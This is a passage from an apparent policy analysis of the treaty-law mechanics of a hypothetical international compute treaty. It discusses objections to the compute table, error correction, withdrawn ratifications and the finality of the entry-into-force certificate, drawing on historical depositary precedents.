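**Objections.** States should have to object to the table before it becomes final, not to the certificate afterwards. In August, few governments would know which ratification would be decisive, so they would have less reason to dispute a figure tactically. The Secretary-General's old 90-day period came after the last ratification and delayed treaties to which nobody objected. Any state that had signed or ratified, or whose own stock was in dispute, could object, but it would have to supply evidence for a different figure, as with the default estimates. If the treaty kept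 national totals secret, each government could challenge its own figure and ask the panel to examine another state's.

**Correction of errors.** Article 79 of the Vienna Convention has a procedure for correcting mistakes in a treaty's text. The depositary proposes a correction and sets a time limit for objections, usually 90 days. If nobody objects, the corrected text replaces the faulty one from the beginning (United Nations (1980)). The Secretary-General allowed only 30 days for the 1962 Coffee Agreement, where the errors were obviously typographical and the signing period would have ended within 90 days. The convention doesn't say whether one state's objection blocks a correction. In practice, according to the United Nations, the Secretary-General has always persuaded the state to withdraw its objection when appropriate.

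The table of compute figures should remain a separate document, as the Kyoto table was, so that the secretariat could correct copying and arithmetic errors itself and tell all states what it had changed. If it had typed 18 million for a state that declared 1.8 million, it could fix the figure without 90 days of consultation. A dispute over whether 100,000 chips were running on the reference date would go to the panel, because it depends on evidence.

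**Withdrawn ratifications.** A state can withdraw its instrument until a treaty's conditions for entry into force have been met, and the depositary then stops counting it. Once they have been met, a withdrawal doesn't undo or delay entry into force. During a recount, nobody knows yet which rule applies. If the state with 1.8 million withdrew on 1 December, the share would fall to 52% and the recount would be pointless. The treaty could forbid withdrawals between the start of a recount and the panel's decision. This ban would bind a government for nine or ten weeks at most and stop it from using the recount to bargain.

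**Finality.** The Secretary-General has had to withdraw a notice of entry into force. A 1930 protocol on statelessness needed ten instruments, and in 1973 Fiji deposited what appeared to be the tenth. One of the other nine had come from China in 1935. The Chinese government replied that it didn't recognise a ratification by "the defunct Government of China". The Secretary-General then decided that the protocol had not met its conditions, and issued a notice that it would not enter into force as announced.

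A compute treaty could likewise give the panel a short time, until 20 January, to cancel its certificate if it found an error that put the share below 60%. After that date the certificate should be final, even if it turns out to be wrong. Epoch AI's correction of Amazon's chip count, which would have lowered a certified 60% to 58.5%, came about two months after the original estimate. If a correction like this could end the treaty, its opponents would keep looking for errors, and states that had already shut down hardware might find that their rivals no longer had to.

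A final certification would be unfair to a state that ratified on condition of 60% participation if the true share was much lower. The treaty could therefore let any member withdraw with 90 days' notice if a later audit found that the share on the reference date was below 56%, the lower end of the recount band. A state that deliberately filed a false declaration would lose that right and face the treaty's penalties, but its declaration wouldn't undo the treaty for everyone else.
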